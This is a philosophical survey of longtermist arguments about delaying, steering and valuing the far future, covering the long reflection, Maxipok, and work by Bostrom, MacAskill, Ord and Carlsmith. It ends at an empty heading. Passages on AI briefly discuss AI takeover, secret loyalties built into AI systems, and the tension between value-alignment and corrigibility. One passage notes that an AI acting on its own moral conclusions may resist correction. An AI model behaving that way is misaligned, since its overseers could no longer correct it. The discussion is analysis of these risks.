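Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could carry out a long reflection without making the decisions it was supposed to postpone. People might have to create a world government to remove the danger of nuclear war, and they might redesign their own minds to think more clearly. Either step could be irreversible, and whether to take it is among the main questions the reflection ought to settle.

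Stocker also doubts that people would keep to the plan. It would require some 500 generations to make sacrifices for descendants they would never meet. A group that broke away early might claim much of the galaxy for itself, and the more people expected this, the more reason they would have to break away first. Stopping them would take authoritarian institutions. Powerful computers might shorten the work to a few days, but somebody would have to build them and could make a mistake in the process.

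Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacks proposals for a reflection lasting anywhere from centuries to a million years. In extracts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, he argues that millions of small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a government to interfere in people's lives far more than preventing nuclear war would. He adds that people would grow used to a static world and come to admire it, and that if ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it for ever.

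One participant in the discussion replied that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction or a future full of suffering. That comparison is fair only if those are the likely alternatives. Another reply was that people could probably tolerate a static society, since most of human history was static by modern standards. But this makes Hanson's fear of a permanent halt more plausible.

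It is also unclear how much people would learn. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that halting physical progress would damage people's ability to reason and to make moral progress. Stocker suspects that the philosophers would defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle did. If some good ways of life exclude others, there may be no single answer to find. In the earlier example, waiting was a mistake if the study was right less than 70% of the time.

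A related essay, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues for delaying extremely powerful technology because its author thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. In the author's view, people should first go through a long process of correcting these flaws, though the process may fail. The concern is plausible, but the people designing that process would have the same flaws.

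Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, makes a different objection to arguments from option value. Some altruists say we should make sure humanity survives even if we suspect that preventing suffering matters most, because wiser descendants can always decide not to settle space. Gloor answers that a future controlled by wise and compassionate people is already one of the safest, and that most future suffering will probably come from worlds in which such people never gain control. If those worlds contain 90% of the expected suffering, leaving the decision to wise descendants can reduce the total by at most 10%. Gloor still gives option value some weight, since our descendants may discover considerations we have missed.

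These objections make a complete halt look unworkable and probably dangerous, but they are weaker against a limited delay. Hanson himself accepts that people might temporarily slow change in a few areas to think about especially important decisions.

### Aiming for a good position

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of the more general idea of a viatopia, an intermediate stage on the way to a near-best future. He thinks people can aim for this stage before they know what that future looks like, just as a teenager can see the point of a good education before knowing what career to choose.

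MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose a final destination, and later generations usually find it horrifying. "Protopians", a name he takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that will not be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will appear together and people will have to rank them. They might need to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser.

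His provisional list of what a society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions that help people choose well, such as a wide range of possible futures and debates in which better arguments tend to win. These aims are attractive on most moral views. But a viatopia is by definition on track for a near-best future, so people who disagree about what makes a future good will also disagree about which conditions lead to one.

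MacAskill wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he compares this to the US Constitutional Convention and says people should lock in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, rather than an outcome. But every process makes some outcomes more likely than others. If settling another star system requires unanimous consent, people will probably settle very few. Choosing a process is therefore still a form of steering, though a milder one, because later people can reject what its founders wanted.

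### Delaying particular decisions

Forethought also proposes more limited delays, including one on expansion into space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that seized resources in the solar system could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Governments could agree now to restrictions that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or if the space economy grows to 1% of the size of the Earth's. They could also add a clause to new treaties requiring international agreement for journeys beyond the solar system.

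Conditional restrictions are easier to accept because they require almost no sacrifice today. Agreement is easiest before anyone knows who would win, but governments consider rapid expansion into space so unlikely in the next few decades that they don't discuss it seriously. By the time they do, one country may be far enough ahead to prefer having no rules.

Slowing an intelligence explosion would postpone many decisions at once. Forethought thinks most leaders would want to slow it if progress became very fast. An economy that doubled every six months would grow a million-fold in ten years, and people in power would have good reason to fear losing it. But if one of two rivals held back, the other might be tempted to speed up. They have a better chance of cooperating if they can observe each other and respond. For example, each could limit how many power stations or chips it builds every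 year. Progress in software is much harder to observe or restrict.

Forethought also considers letting one country or coalition get so far ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead, or having a single international project develop the technology. Either would reduce the pressure to race but could give one body enough power to decide the future alone. Forethought therefore prefers versions that divide power among several companies or democratic countries.

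Making laws expire is the easiest of these proposals to implement. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. If AI makes society change much faster, the limit could instead be a certain amount of computation. Jefferson chose 19 years because mortality tables showed that most adults alive at any time would be dead by then. He thought that enforcing a law for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

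The founders of Intelsat, the satellite network, had a more practical motive for starting with interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join because they weren't committing themselves for ever. This is a useful precedent for a new institution whose members don't yet know what they want from it, but it is less useful for restraining a country that already has what it wants, because such a country may refuse to renegotiate.

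Expiry dates are a poor way to protect commitments we are confident about. A ban on slavery that came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 95% chance of being renewed each time, would have only an 8% chance of lasting a thousand years. Forethought recommends temporary commitments mainly for questions that people don't yet know how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and how to divide up outer space.

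### What delay costs

"Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom, 2003) showed that even a very long delay in settling space can be worthwhile if it makes existential catastrophe less likely, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. This holds even for someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, although every year of delay forgoes an enormous number of possible lives. If the future would last a billion years and each year would be equally good, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

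In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what would be best for people already alive, and reaches a very different result. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery, and he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

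In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it with a probability *x* of disaster increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to 33%.

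Besides launching a technology now or never, people could launch it later, when it is safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually short. If safety improves very quickly, a brief wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. He expects safety to improve especially quickly once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

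His assumption about death rates overstates how many people would die during a short pause. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk of disaster is 20%, a death rate of 2.5% means that a year's pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 percentage points. At the actual death rate, 0.6 points would be enough. The overstatement shrinks for longer delays, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

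Bostrom's two papers differ mostly in whose interests they count. A long delay for a small gain in safety is worth accepting if future generations get equal weight, but not if only people already alive matter. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom does conclude that speeding up development would often be best for existing people, but he says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

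His list of ways a pause could go wrong matters even to people who reject his focus on existing people. Governments might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might move to military projects or to less scrupulous countries. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ends. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban might never be lifted. Several of these would make a delay bring about what it was meant to prevent, which is the case where waiting stopped being worthwhile at a risk of 19%.

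### Risk aversion and extinction

People who worry about catastrophe often say that we should avoid taking risks with the future. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that aversion to risk might favour a peaceful end to humanity over an attempt to secure its survival.

Pettigrew starts from ordinary preferences. A birdwatcher can go to a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or to one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure. The second trip has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems rational to choose the first. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows such choices by giving more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best.

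In Buchak's theory, a function *R* changes the weight of each outcome. The best outcome, with probability *p*, gets the weight *R*(*p*), and the worst, with probability *s*, gets 1 − *R*(1 − *s*). If *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, a person is moderately risk-averse and values an even chance of seeing 100 species about as much as a guaranteed 35.

Pettigrew then assumes that a long and wonderful future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A long future of misery is worth −10¹⁹ and has a probability of 1 in ten million. A mediocre future is by far the most likely, and early extinction has a probability of 1 in 100. These are his two extreme outcomes:

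| | Wonderful future | Miserable future |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in ordinary expected value | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Contribution to ordinary expected value | 10¹⁴ | −10¹² |
| Weight for the risk-averse person | about 1 in 32 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |
| Contribution for the risk-averse person | about 3 × 10¹¹ | about −1.5 × 10¹² |

Ordinary expected value strongly favours survival. But for the risk-averse person, the miserable future outweighs the wonderful one by nearly five to one, and the mediocre futures add too little to make up the difference. Anything that makes survival more likely also makes misery more likely, so she should prefer to hasten extinction.

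Pettigrew argues that people who aren't risk-averse may have to reach the same verdict. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight, roped together on a dangerous mountain, whom she can't consult. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit, and three would rather turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so someone deciding for all of humanity should perhaps be risk-averse too.

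Jonas's principles conflict in this example. He wanted to prioritize the worst prognosis and never gamble with humanity's existence, but here the worst prognosis is that humanity survives in misery. His reference to the "essence" of humanity may cover such a future, but it doesn't settle which danger to accept when reducing one increases the other.

Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and Pettigrew doesn't say which lesson to draw. The result also depends on his numbers. If the miserable future were a tenth as likely as he assumes, the moderately risk-averse person would favour survival. They would also favour it if art, science and other achievements made the wonderful future several times more valuable and the miserable one contained nothing equally bad.

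Pettigrew also considers spending part of the money on making the future better if humanity survives. A fairly small improvement is enough for a moderately risk-averse person to favour survival, though a very cautious one needs a much larger improvement. People who fear a long and miserable future therefore have a reason to try to improve it, and restraint may not be enough to do that.

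## The case for steering, and whether preventing catastrophe is enough

People who try to improve a future they fear are steering. To justify this for the sake of the far future, they need four premises:

1. Some of the futures that could happen are much better than others.
2. People alive now can change how likely these futures are, and the change will last.
3. They can sometimes tell which acts make a better future more likely.
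4. Nobody else would make the same improvement anyway.

These premises leave open what to aim for. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible should make avoiding existential catastrophe "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a more general rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

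Following Maxipok is a form of steering with one aim, preventing existential catastrophe. It doesn't require knowing what the best future looks like, which is an advantage if only a few possible futures are close to the best and nobody knows which ones. Even rival governments might agree to prevent catastrophe, whereas a more ambitious goal would probably divide them. But people who pursue only this aim may miss other ways to improve the long-term future that matter just as much.

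### Splitting an act's impact in two

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that she is. They compare each act with a baseline, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. If an existential catastrophe is worth 0, four quantities determine the impact of an act x compared with the baseline b:

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does x.
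- Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if someone does x and no catastrophe happens.
- Kb is the same expected value under the baseline.

The impact of x is PxKx − PbKb, which equals

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the act's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

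In the imaginary case of the strong world government, refusing is the baseline, with a 0.99 probability of survival (Pb) and a future worth 100 if we survive (Kb). Accepting removes the 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse, so Px is 1 and Kx is 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Accepting therefore does 4 units of harm overall, but a follower of Maxipok counts only the +1. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". Accepting the world government would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

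The formula also shows that the two kinds of impact depend on each other. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100, raising the future's value from 10 to 50 would increase the value of each percentage point of survival probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

MacAskill estimates that humanity, if it survives, will achieve only 5% to 10% of what it could. Suppose the figure is 10%, so K is 10, and humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Eliminating the remaining risk would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, while raising K from 10 to 20 would add 0.8 × 10 = 8. This calculation shows how much we could gain by improving the future, but not how difficult that would be.

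One imaginary case can't refute a rule of thumb, because every rule of thumb sometimes fails. MacAskill and Assadi therefore test the more precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest long-run stakes, any act that is near-best overall is also very close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an act that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This standard is demanding, so people who use Maxipok as a rough guide can reject the claim and still ask whether any other simple rule would serve them better.

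### Whether the future is all or nothing

Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this division Dichotomy and define it as the claim that, whatever anyone does now, the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to zero or close to some very high level.

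If Dichotomy is true, Maxipok makes sense. Suppose every possible future is worth either 0 to 1 or 97 to 100. Improving a good future adds at most 3 units, while turning a catastrophe into a good future adds at least 96. As long as people can reduce the probability of catastrophe, they have little reason to do anything else.

Two arguments for Dichotomy are that good civilisations will converge on the best one, and that value has a ceiling low enough to reach easily. Both have the problems described earlier. Another argument uses a hypothetical good, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", that produces the most value from a given amount of resources. Suppose valorium produces more than a thousand times as much value as nearly any other likely use of the same resources. A civilisation devoted to valorium would then have an enormously good future, and any other civilisation's future would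 be nearly worthless by comparison.

To test this, MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as their own best experiences and three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so someone who thinks the best possible experience is several thousand times better than their own best should choose the three days. MacAskill and Assadi find the ten years at least as attractive. They admit that this may only show a lack of imagination, since there is no reason to expect that evolution gave humans the greatest joy a mind can feel, and they remain agnostic.

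Their two general arguments against Dichotomy don't depend on the answer to that question. One is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If people who want valorium control 30% of the galaxies and everyone else wastes theirs, the future is worth about 30% of the best one. Raising their share to 31% would make the future better without preventing a catastrophe.

The strength of this argument depends on how many groups there are. Suppose 10,000 groups have equal shares, and each independently has a 30% chance of choosing valorium. The total value will then nearly always be between 29% and 31% of the best possible, so nearly all futures in which humanity survives will be about equally good. Changing one group's mind would hardly matter, though making every group wiser would. The argument is stronger if a few great powers divide everything among themselves.

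Their other general argument is that we should be uncertain whether Dichotomy is true. Someone who gives it a 60% chance, and otherwise expects value to vary smoothly, should still give substantial probability to futures of intermediate value. A defender of Dichotomy could answer that if the best futures are vastly better on the theories that support it, those theories should dominate the decision even if they are unlikely.

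MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Suppose we give a 1% chance to the view that valorium is 1,000 times better than ordinary goods. A view on which it is 100,000 times better will have at least as much influence unless we give that view less than a 0.01% chance. An even smaller chance is enough for a view on which it is ten billion times better, and so on, until the expected value has no finite limit. This is a good reason to distrust this way of comparing theories, but it doesn't show which way to use instead.

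One reader of the essay thought that MacAskill and Assadi had chosen an unnecessarily strong version of Dichotomy, and defended a weaker one. On this version, most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. The reader accepted some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

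Whether the weaker version is true depends on how severe permanent mistakes usually are. In the model where the future's value is the product of ten factors, a lock-in that cuts one factor from 80% to 5% destroys 15/16 of that value, which is a catastrophe. If the factor falls only to 40%, half the value is lost, but that loss counts for nothing under Maxipok. A law that let people mistreat digital minds forever might be a mistake of the first kind, and a somewhat unfair division of space might be one of the second. Nobody has shown that the first kind is much more common.

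Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note that if humanity lives happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never settles space, that may count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity has achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential. On such a broad definition, Maxipok covers much of what MacAskill wants people to do, but it still leaves out anything that makes the future 5% or 50% worse. MacAskill and Assadi would rather work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

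### Four ways to change a trajectory

To compare reducing risk with other lasting changes, Ord describes four simple changes to the curve that shows how good things are over time. Let v₀ be the value of a year today, v̄ the average value of a year over the whole future, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and T the number of years humanity has left. The examples use T = 1 million, v₀ = 1, v̄ = 9 and v₁ = 10, which gives a total value of 9 million.

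| Change | What it does | Value it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens d years earlier | (v₁ − v₀) × d | One year earlier adds 9 |
| Speed-up | Progress runs faster by a factor s | (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × T | 1% faster adds about 9,900 |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount g | g × T | 0.01 better adds 10,000 |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by a factor e | (e − 1) × v̄ × T | 1% better adds 90,000 |

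The formulas for advancements and speed-ups assume that an outside event fixes the date of humanity's end. If progress brings the end forward too, moving everything forward by a year would lose 1 unit, and speeding everything up by 1% would lose about 89,000. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that our ignorance about whether this happens undermines the general case for faster progress. He thinks that unless we can find out more, we should try to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which changes humanity's direction as well as its pace.

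Reducing the risk of an imminent catastrophe has almost the same effect as an enhancement. If people raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81%, they multiply the expected value of the future by 81/80, which is like making every future year 1.25% better. Both benefits grow in proportion to the length of the future and to its average value, so a longtermist can't defend Maxipok just by pointing out how long the future might be.

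It does matter when we compare risk reduction with an advancement. In the example, bringing everything forward by a year is worth no more than improving humanity's chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks a year's advancement might take about as much effort as everyone alive working for a year, and that reducing the risk by that amount would be much easier.

He also asks whether each improvement would have happened anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, which makes it a better candidate for a lasting speed-up.

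An apparent enhancement can lose nearly all its value if somebody else would have made it later. Suppose a reform makes life 1% better, but would otherwise have happened 100 years later. If each of those years is about as good as today, the reform adds 0.01 × 1 × 100 = 1 unit instead of 90,000. Improving values shortly before a lock-in is more likely to have a lasting effect, as is saving something irreplaceable, such as a species. Preventing extinction is the most likely to have one, since nobody would be left to reverse an extinction.

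### How many good opportunities there are

Greaves and Tarsney think that the usual argument for longtermism supports much less than many longtermists believe. It supports what they call minimal longtermism, the view that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism adds three claims:

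- There are many different ways to make the far future much better in expectation.
- Effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision.
- Both claims would probably remain true for decades even if people spent more than half of the world's output on improving the far future.

"Minimal and Expansive Longtermism" doesn't reject expansive longtermism but finds the evidence for it much weaker than the evidence for the minimal form. It says that trying to influence the far future generally has "a strong air of intractability", because predictions become less reliable the further ahead we look. Extinction is an exception, since it is obvious why its effects would last.

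Several of the best other opportunities they find are indirect ways of reducing existential risk. For example, more than half of the world's countries have human and animal health systems that fall below minimum international standards. Bringing those systems up to standard would help governments detect a pandemic wherever it started. An estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie implies that this would probably save more lives per dollar than bed nets, even counting only the lives saved by preventing extinction.

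Greaves and Tarsney also find some promise in two projects with other aims: investing money for later altruists to spend, and settling space sooner, before the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach. They are less convinced by faster economic growth on Earth. If wellbeing eventually levels off, faster growth mainly gets us to that level sooner, which is an advancement in Ord's terms.

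They are very uncertain about trying to improve moral values and political institutions. Huge numbers of people have been trying this for thousands of years, in competing directions, so one more person may make little difference. There is also no clear reason why an improvement would last, and any estimate of its value relies on subjective guesses. They suggest we might start by assuming that any given choice has only a tiny effect on the far future, and change our minds only slightly in response to weak evidence.

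An AI that enforced a constitution indefinitely, as Finnveden and colleagues describe, could make an improvement last. But it wouldn't reduce competition to shape the future, because everyone with an interest in the constitution's contents will try to influence it if they expect it to be permanent.

Each extra dollar spent on reducing existential risk may also do less good as total spending grows. Greaves and Tarsney assume, for illustration, that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, and that the world currently spends about $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its output. If an extra dollar spent on reducing risk does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal share of world output to spend on risk reduction is only about 0.25%. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal share is about 71%.

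Greaves and Tarsney say some longtermists believe the lower ratio and others the higher one. If the lower ratio is right, people could meet Maxipok's most urgent demands with fairly small sacrifices and would then have to look for other ways to do good. If the higher ratio is right, Maxipok could justify enormous sacrifices by people alive today. Greaves and Tarsney doubt that a society would tolerate those sacrifices for long. They also point out that a claim about which outcome is best doesn't by itself determine how much anyone is obliged to give up.

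### What people could try to steer

Most of MacAskill's proposals for Forethought concern decisions that people might soon have to make because of advanced AI. He presents them as untested ideas and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

Whichever company or country builds superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government, because its leaders would decide whom the system obeys. MacAskill therefore wants several countries to build it together, or a single country to divide control among many people and institutions. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which supply essential parts of the chip industry, could also protect their bargaining power by building more factories and data centres, so that no country can easily build superintelligence alone.

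Power could become concentrated inside a country too. A leader might make AI systems loyal to them personally, someone might build secret loyalties into the systems, or a small group might keep the most dangerous capabilities for itself. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and having armed forces buy their AI from several suppliers.

Another set of proposals concerns the values that developers give to AI. Safety researchers can try to make an AI want to do good (value-alignment), make it accept correction from people (corrigibility), or make it unable to do harm even if it tries (control). Someone who only wants to prevent an AI takeover could use whichever works best. MacAskill gives extra weight to value-alignment, partly because political leaders will probably rely on AI for advice, and we would rather they had honest advisers than flatterers.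 And if AI systems take over, their values will determine whether they fill the universe with suffering, leave it without anything of value, or build a civilisation we would consider fairly good.

He would like AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and to want to discover what is right. A flawed method of moral reflection can correct itself, whereas an AI with flawed values will probably try to keep them. But he expects companies to prefer systems that make predictable and uncontroversial judgements. His preference also conflicts with corrigibility, since an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may resist correction by people who think it is wrong.

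MacAskill also wants people to discuss the rights of AI systems before owning such systems becomes normal. Companies may train their systems not to ask for rights, because ownership is profitable. Public discussion has so far focused on whether AI can be conscious and suffer, and he thinks it should also cover property, pay and voting. He has no proposal for how humans and digital beings should share power. Giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it harder for humans to stay in control, and giving them too few could mean that most of the beings who will ever live are permanently mistreated.

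Space raises similar problems. MacAskill thinks the likely rule is "seizers keepers", which lets whoever reaches a resource first hold it indefinitely. Dividing everything equally might be fairer, but people would have to decide whether future generations and digital beings get shares, what owners may do with their property, and how many star systems to leave untouched. He expects governments to take this seriously only a few years before large-scale settlement begins. For now, so few people are experts in space law that a small group could bring the problem to their attention.

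MacAskill also considers catastrophes that kill billions of people without causing extinction. A pandemic is far more likely to do this than to cause extinction. If humanity would recover, Maxipok gives no special reason to prevent such a catastrophe. But MacAskill argues that the survivors might be less democratic, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas, in which case the catastrophe would make the long-term future worse even if it left the chance of survival unchanged.

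Some of these aims conflict with reducing existential risk. A single, tightly controlled project might be the safest way to develop superintelligence, but it could also help a small group take over the world. If a surviving future has a value of 100, and the project cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but made that future 10% worse, its existential impact would be 0.05 × 100 = +5 and its trajectory impact 0.95 × (90 − 100) = −9.5, so it would do more harm than good. If it made the future only 3% worse, the trajectory impact would be about −2.9, and the project would be worthwhile. Governments may face a choice like this without knowing how much the project would reduce the risk or worsen the future.

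### Whether steering can work

Davidmanheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that people know far more about preventing catastrophe than about making the future better. They know the most plausible sources of existential risk and have at least some ideas about how to avoid them. But the quality of the future has "no singular control knob". Society is too complex to predict over several centuries, and most attempts to improve it might help in some plausible futures and do harm in others. There is also little historical evidence about how to guide a civilisation for thousands of years.

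One reader responded by listing deliberate changes that have improved the world, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the ban on poison gas. These are evidence that people can recognise and achieve moral improvements. They are weaker evidence about the far future, because even the oldest have lasted only a few centuries and we don't know whether they would have happened anyway.

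Other readers argued that technology will make steering easier. If developers can build powerful AI systems with stable, well-understood goals, those systems could pursue those goals for as long as civilisation lasts. More generally, people may learn to design institutions that maintain themselves. Davidmanheim replied that alignment researchers are already trying to give AI the right goals, and that most people would regard this as reducing existential risk. That is a fair point about which projects to fund, but it weakens his contrast between reducing risk and improving the future. If the same research does both, it can't be practical for only one of them.

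His objection also applies to Maxipok. The value of preventing a catastrophe is (Px − Pb)Kb, so we can't estimate it without some idea of Kb, the value of the future if humanity survives. If all we know is that Kb lies between −40 and +60, each percentage point added to the chance of survival is worth between −0.4 and +0.6. Davidmanheim answers that people can want to prevent extinction without caring about the very long run, since they might care mainly about, for example, the next two or three centuries. This is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so is the best way to improve the far future.

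Someone who doubts that any other change will last can't simply fall back on Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi point out that such a person should try to maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. That aim would be met even if an AI killed everyone and then built a lasting civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be a catastrophe must believe that who controls the future can have lasting effects on its value.

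The value of preventing catastrophe also depends on what happens afterwards. Southan summarises an argument by Thorstad that halving this century's risk of extinction may be much less valuable than longtermists assume. If the risk is high in every century, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, and if it is low, there is little risk to remove.

In a simple model, every century carries the same risk r, and each century that humanity survives is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r. Surviving this century is worth 1/r, which is 1 for the century itself plus (1 − r)/r for the future after it. Halving the risk for this century alone raises the chance of surviving it by r/2, so the benefit is r/2 × 1/r = ½. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of civilisation, whether r is 20% or 0.2%.

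The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 centuries. So anyone who thinks preventing catastrophe has astronomical value must expect humanity to become very safe and stay that way.

If a world government or a system of loyal AI made humanity that safe, it might also preserve the values and institutions of the people who set it up. Their choices could then matter for as long as the safety lasted. But humanity might instead become safe by spreading across many star systems while its values kept changing. Preventing extinction could then have a lasting benefit even if the effects of most attempts to improve values faded.

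Davidmanheim is probably right that it is easier to find useful ways to reduce risk than to improve the future if humanity survives. A researcher can help to prevent a pandemic without knowing how to run a good society, though she still has to assume that survival is better than extinction. Someone who wants to improve the future must also know which ways of organising society are better. *Beyond Maxipok* suggests a less demanding approach. A great outcome will almost certainly require a good process of reflection, so people could prepare the world to begin one without yet committing to a particular version. They would still need to recognise which preparations help. For example, a government might sincerely set up a council to guide humanity's reflection and find, a generation later, that the council had suppressed its critics.

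## Who may steer, and on whose values

A council that suppressed its critics might sincerely believe it was guiding humanity well. But even if some people really could steer the long-run future and make the change last, it might be wrong for them to do it. Later people may be entitled to choose their own values, the people steering may be mistaken about what is good or how to achieve it, and one group may be acting against everyone else's judgement.

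### Power over people not yet born

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued against shaping later people's values in his wartime lectures, *The Abolition of Man* (Distributed Proofreaders Canada e-book, 2015). He held that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others and, over long periods, of earlier generations over later ones. If one generation could give its descendants whatever character it liked, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, however good their machines, because their ancestors would have decided how they used them. Even within that generation, a few hundred planners might decide for billions of people.

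Lewis called these planners the Conditioners. Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but they had little power, and they believed they were bound by the moral law they taught. He compared these teachers to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The Conditioners would treat morality as something they manufacture. They couldn't appeal to duty or to the survival of the species, because they would have to decide whether people should go on caring about those things. Lewis concluded that they would follow only their own impulses.

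The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in a 2024 series of essays on AI and control of the future. He accepts part of it, namely that even a fully democratic decision about the future's values would involve only a tiny fraction of the people it affected. Ten billion voters would be one-millionth of the 10¹⁶ future people that Bostrom's estimate implies.

But Carlsmith thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. If there is no objective moral law, on Lewis's view every parent who teaches a child to share is imposing a personal preference. The parent can't avoid this problem by asking what the child would want, because a small child has no settled values.

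Carlsmith also distinguishes creating a person from changing one. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will want only to make paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty and be glad to be alive. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewriting her brain. Bob has no earlier values for you to override, and he can deliberate as freely as anyone else, even if you predicted what he would decide. Since almost everything we do changes who will be born, most of our influence on the far future is more like creating Bob than rewriting Alice.

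This is a good answer to the claim that any influence enslaves people, but being glad to exist can't be the only test. As Carlsmith points out, a dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

When someone influences people who already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether those people consent, understand what is happening, and can refuse, and whether the influence works through argument or by directly altering their brains. Future generations can't consent or refuse because they don't exist yet, but one reader of his essay suggested that they are freer if they can find out that somebody chose their values, and can then reject them.

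The dictator's copies would fail this test if he had made them unable to doubt him. The test is harder to apply to the citizens Finnveden and colleagues imagine, who could carry out a reform but whose designers made sure they would never want to. Their ability to reform is little protection if they will never use it, so it seems reasonable to also ask whether later people will meet rival views and have some reason to take them seriously.

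If we refuse to steer, accident, natural selection and less scrupulous people will shape later people's values instead, so refusing doesn't give them a free choice. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer these influences to careful steering, though he grants that blind natural forces can't oppress anyone the way a tyrant can. Someone who thinks domination is wrong in itself might therefore accept somewhat worse values if nobody had imposed them.

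### Whether fragile value is a reason to seize control

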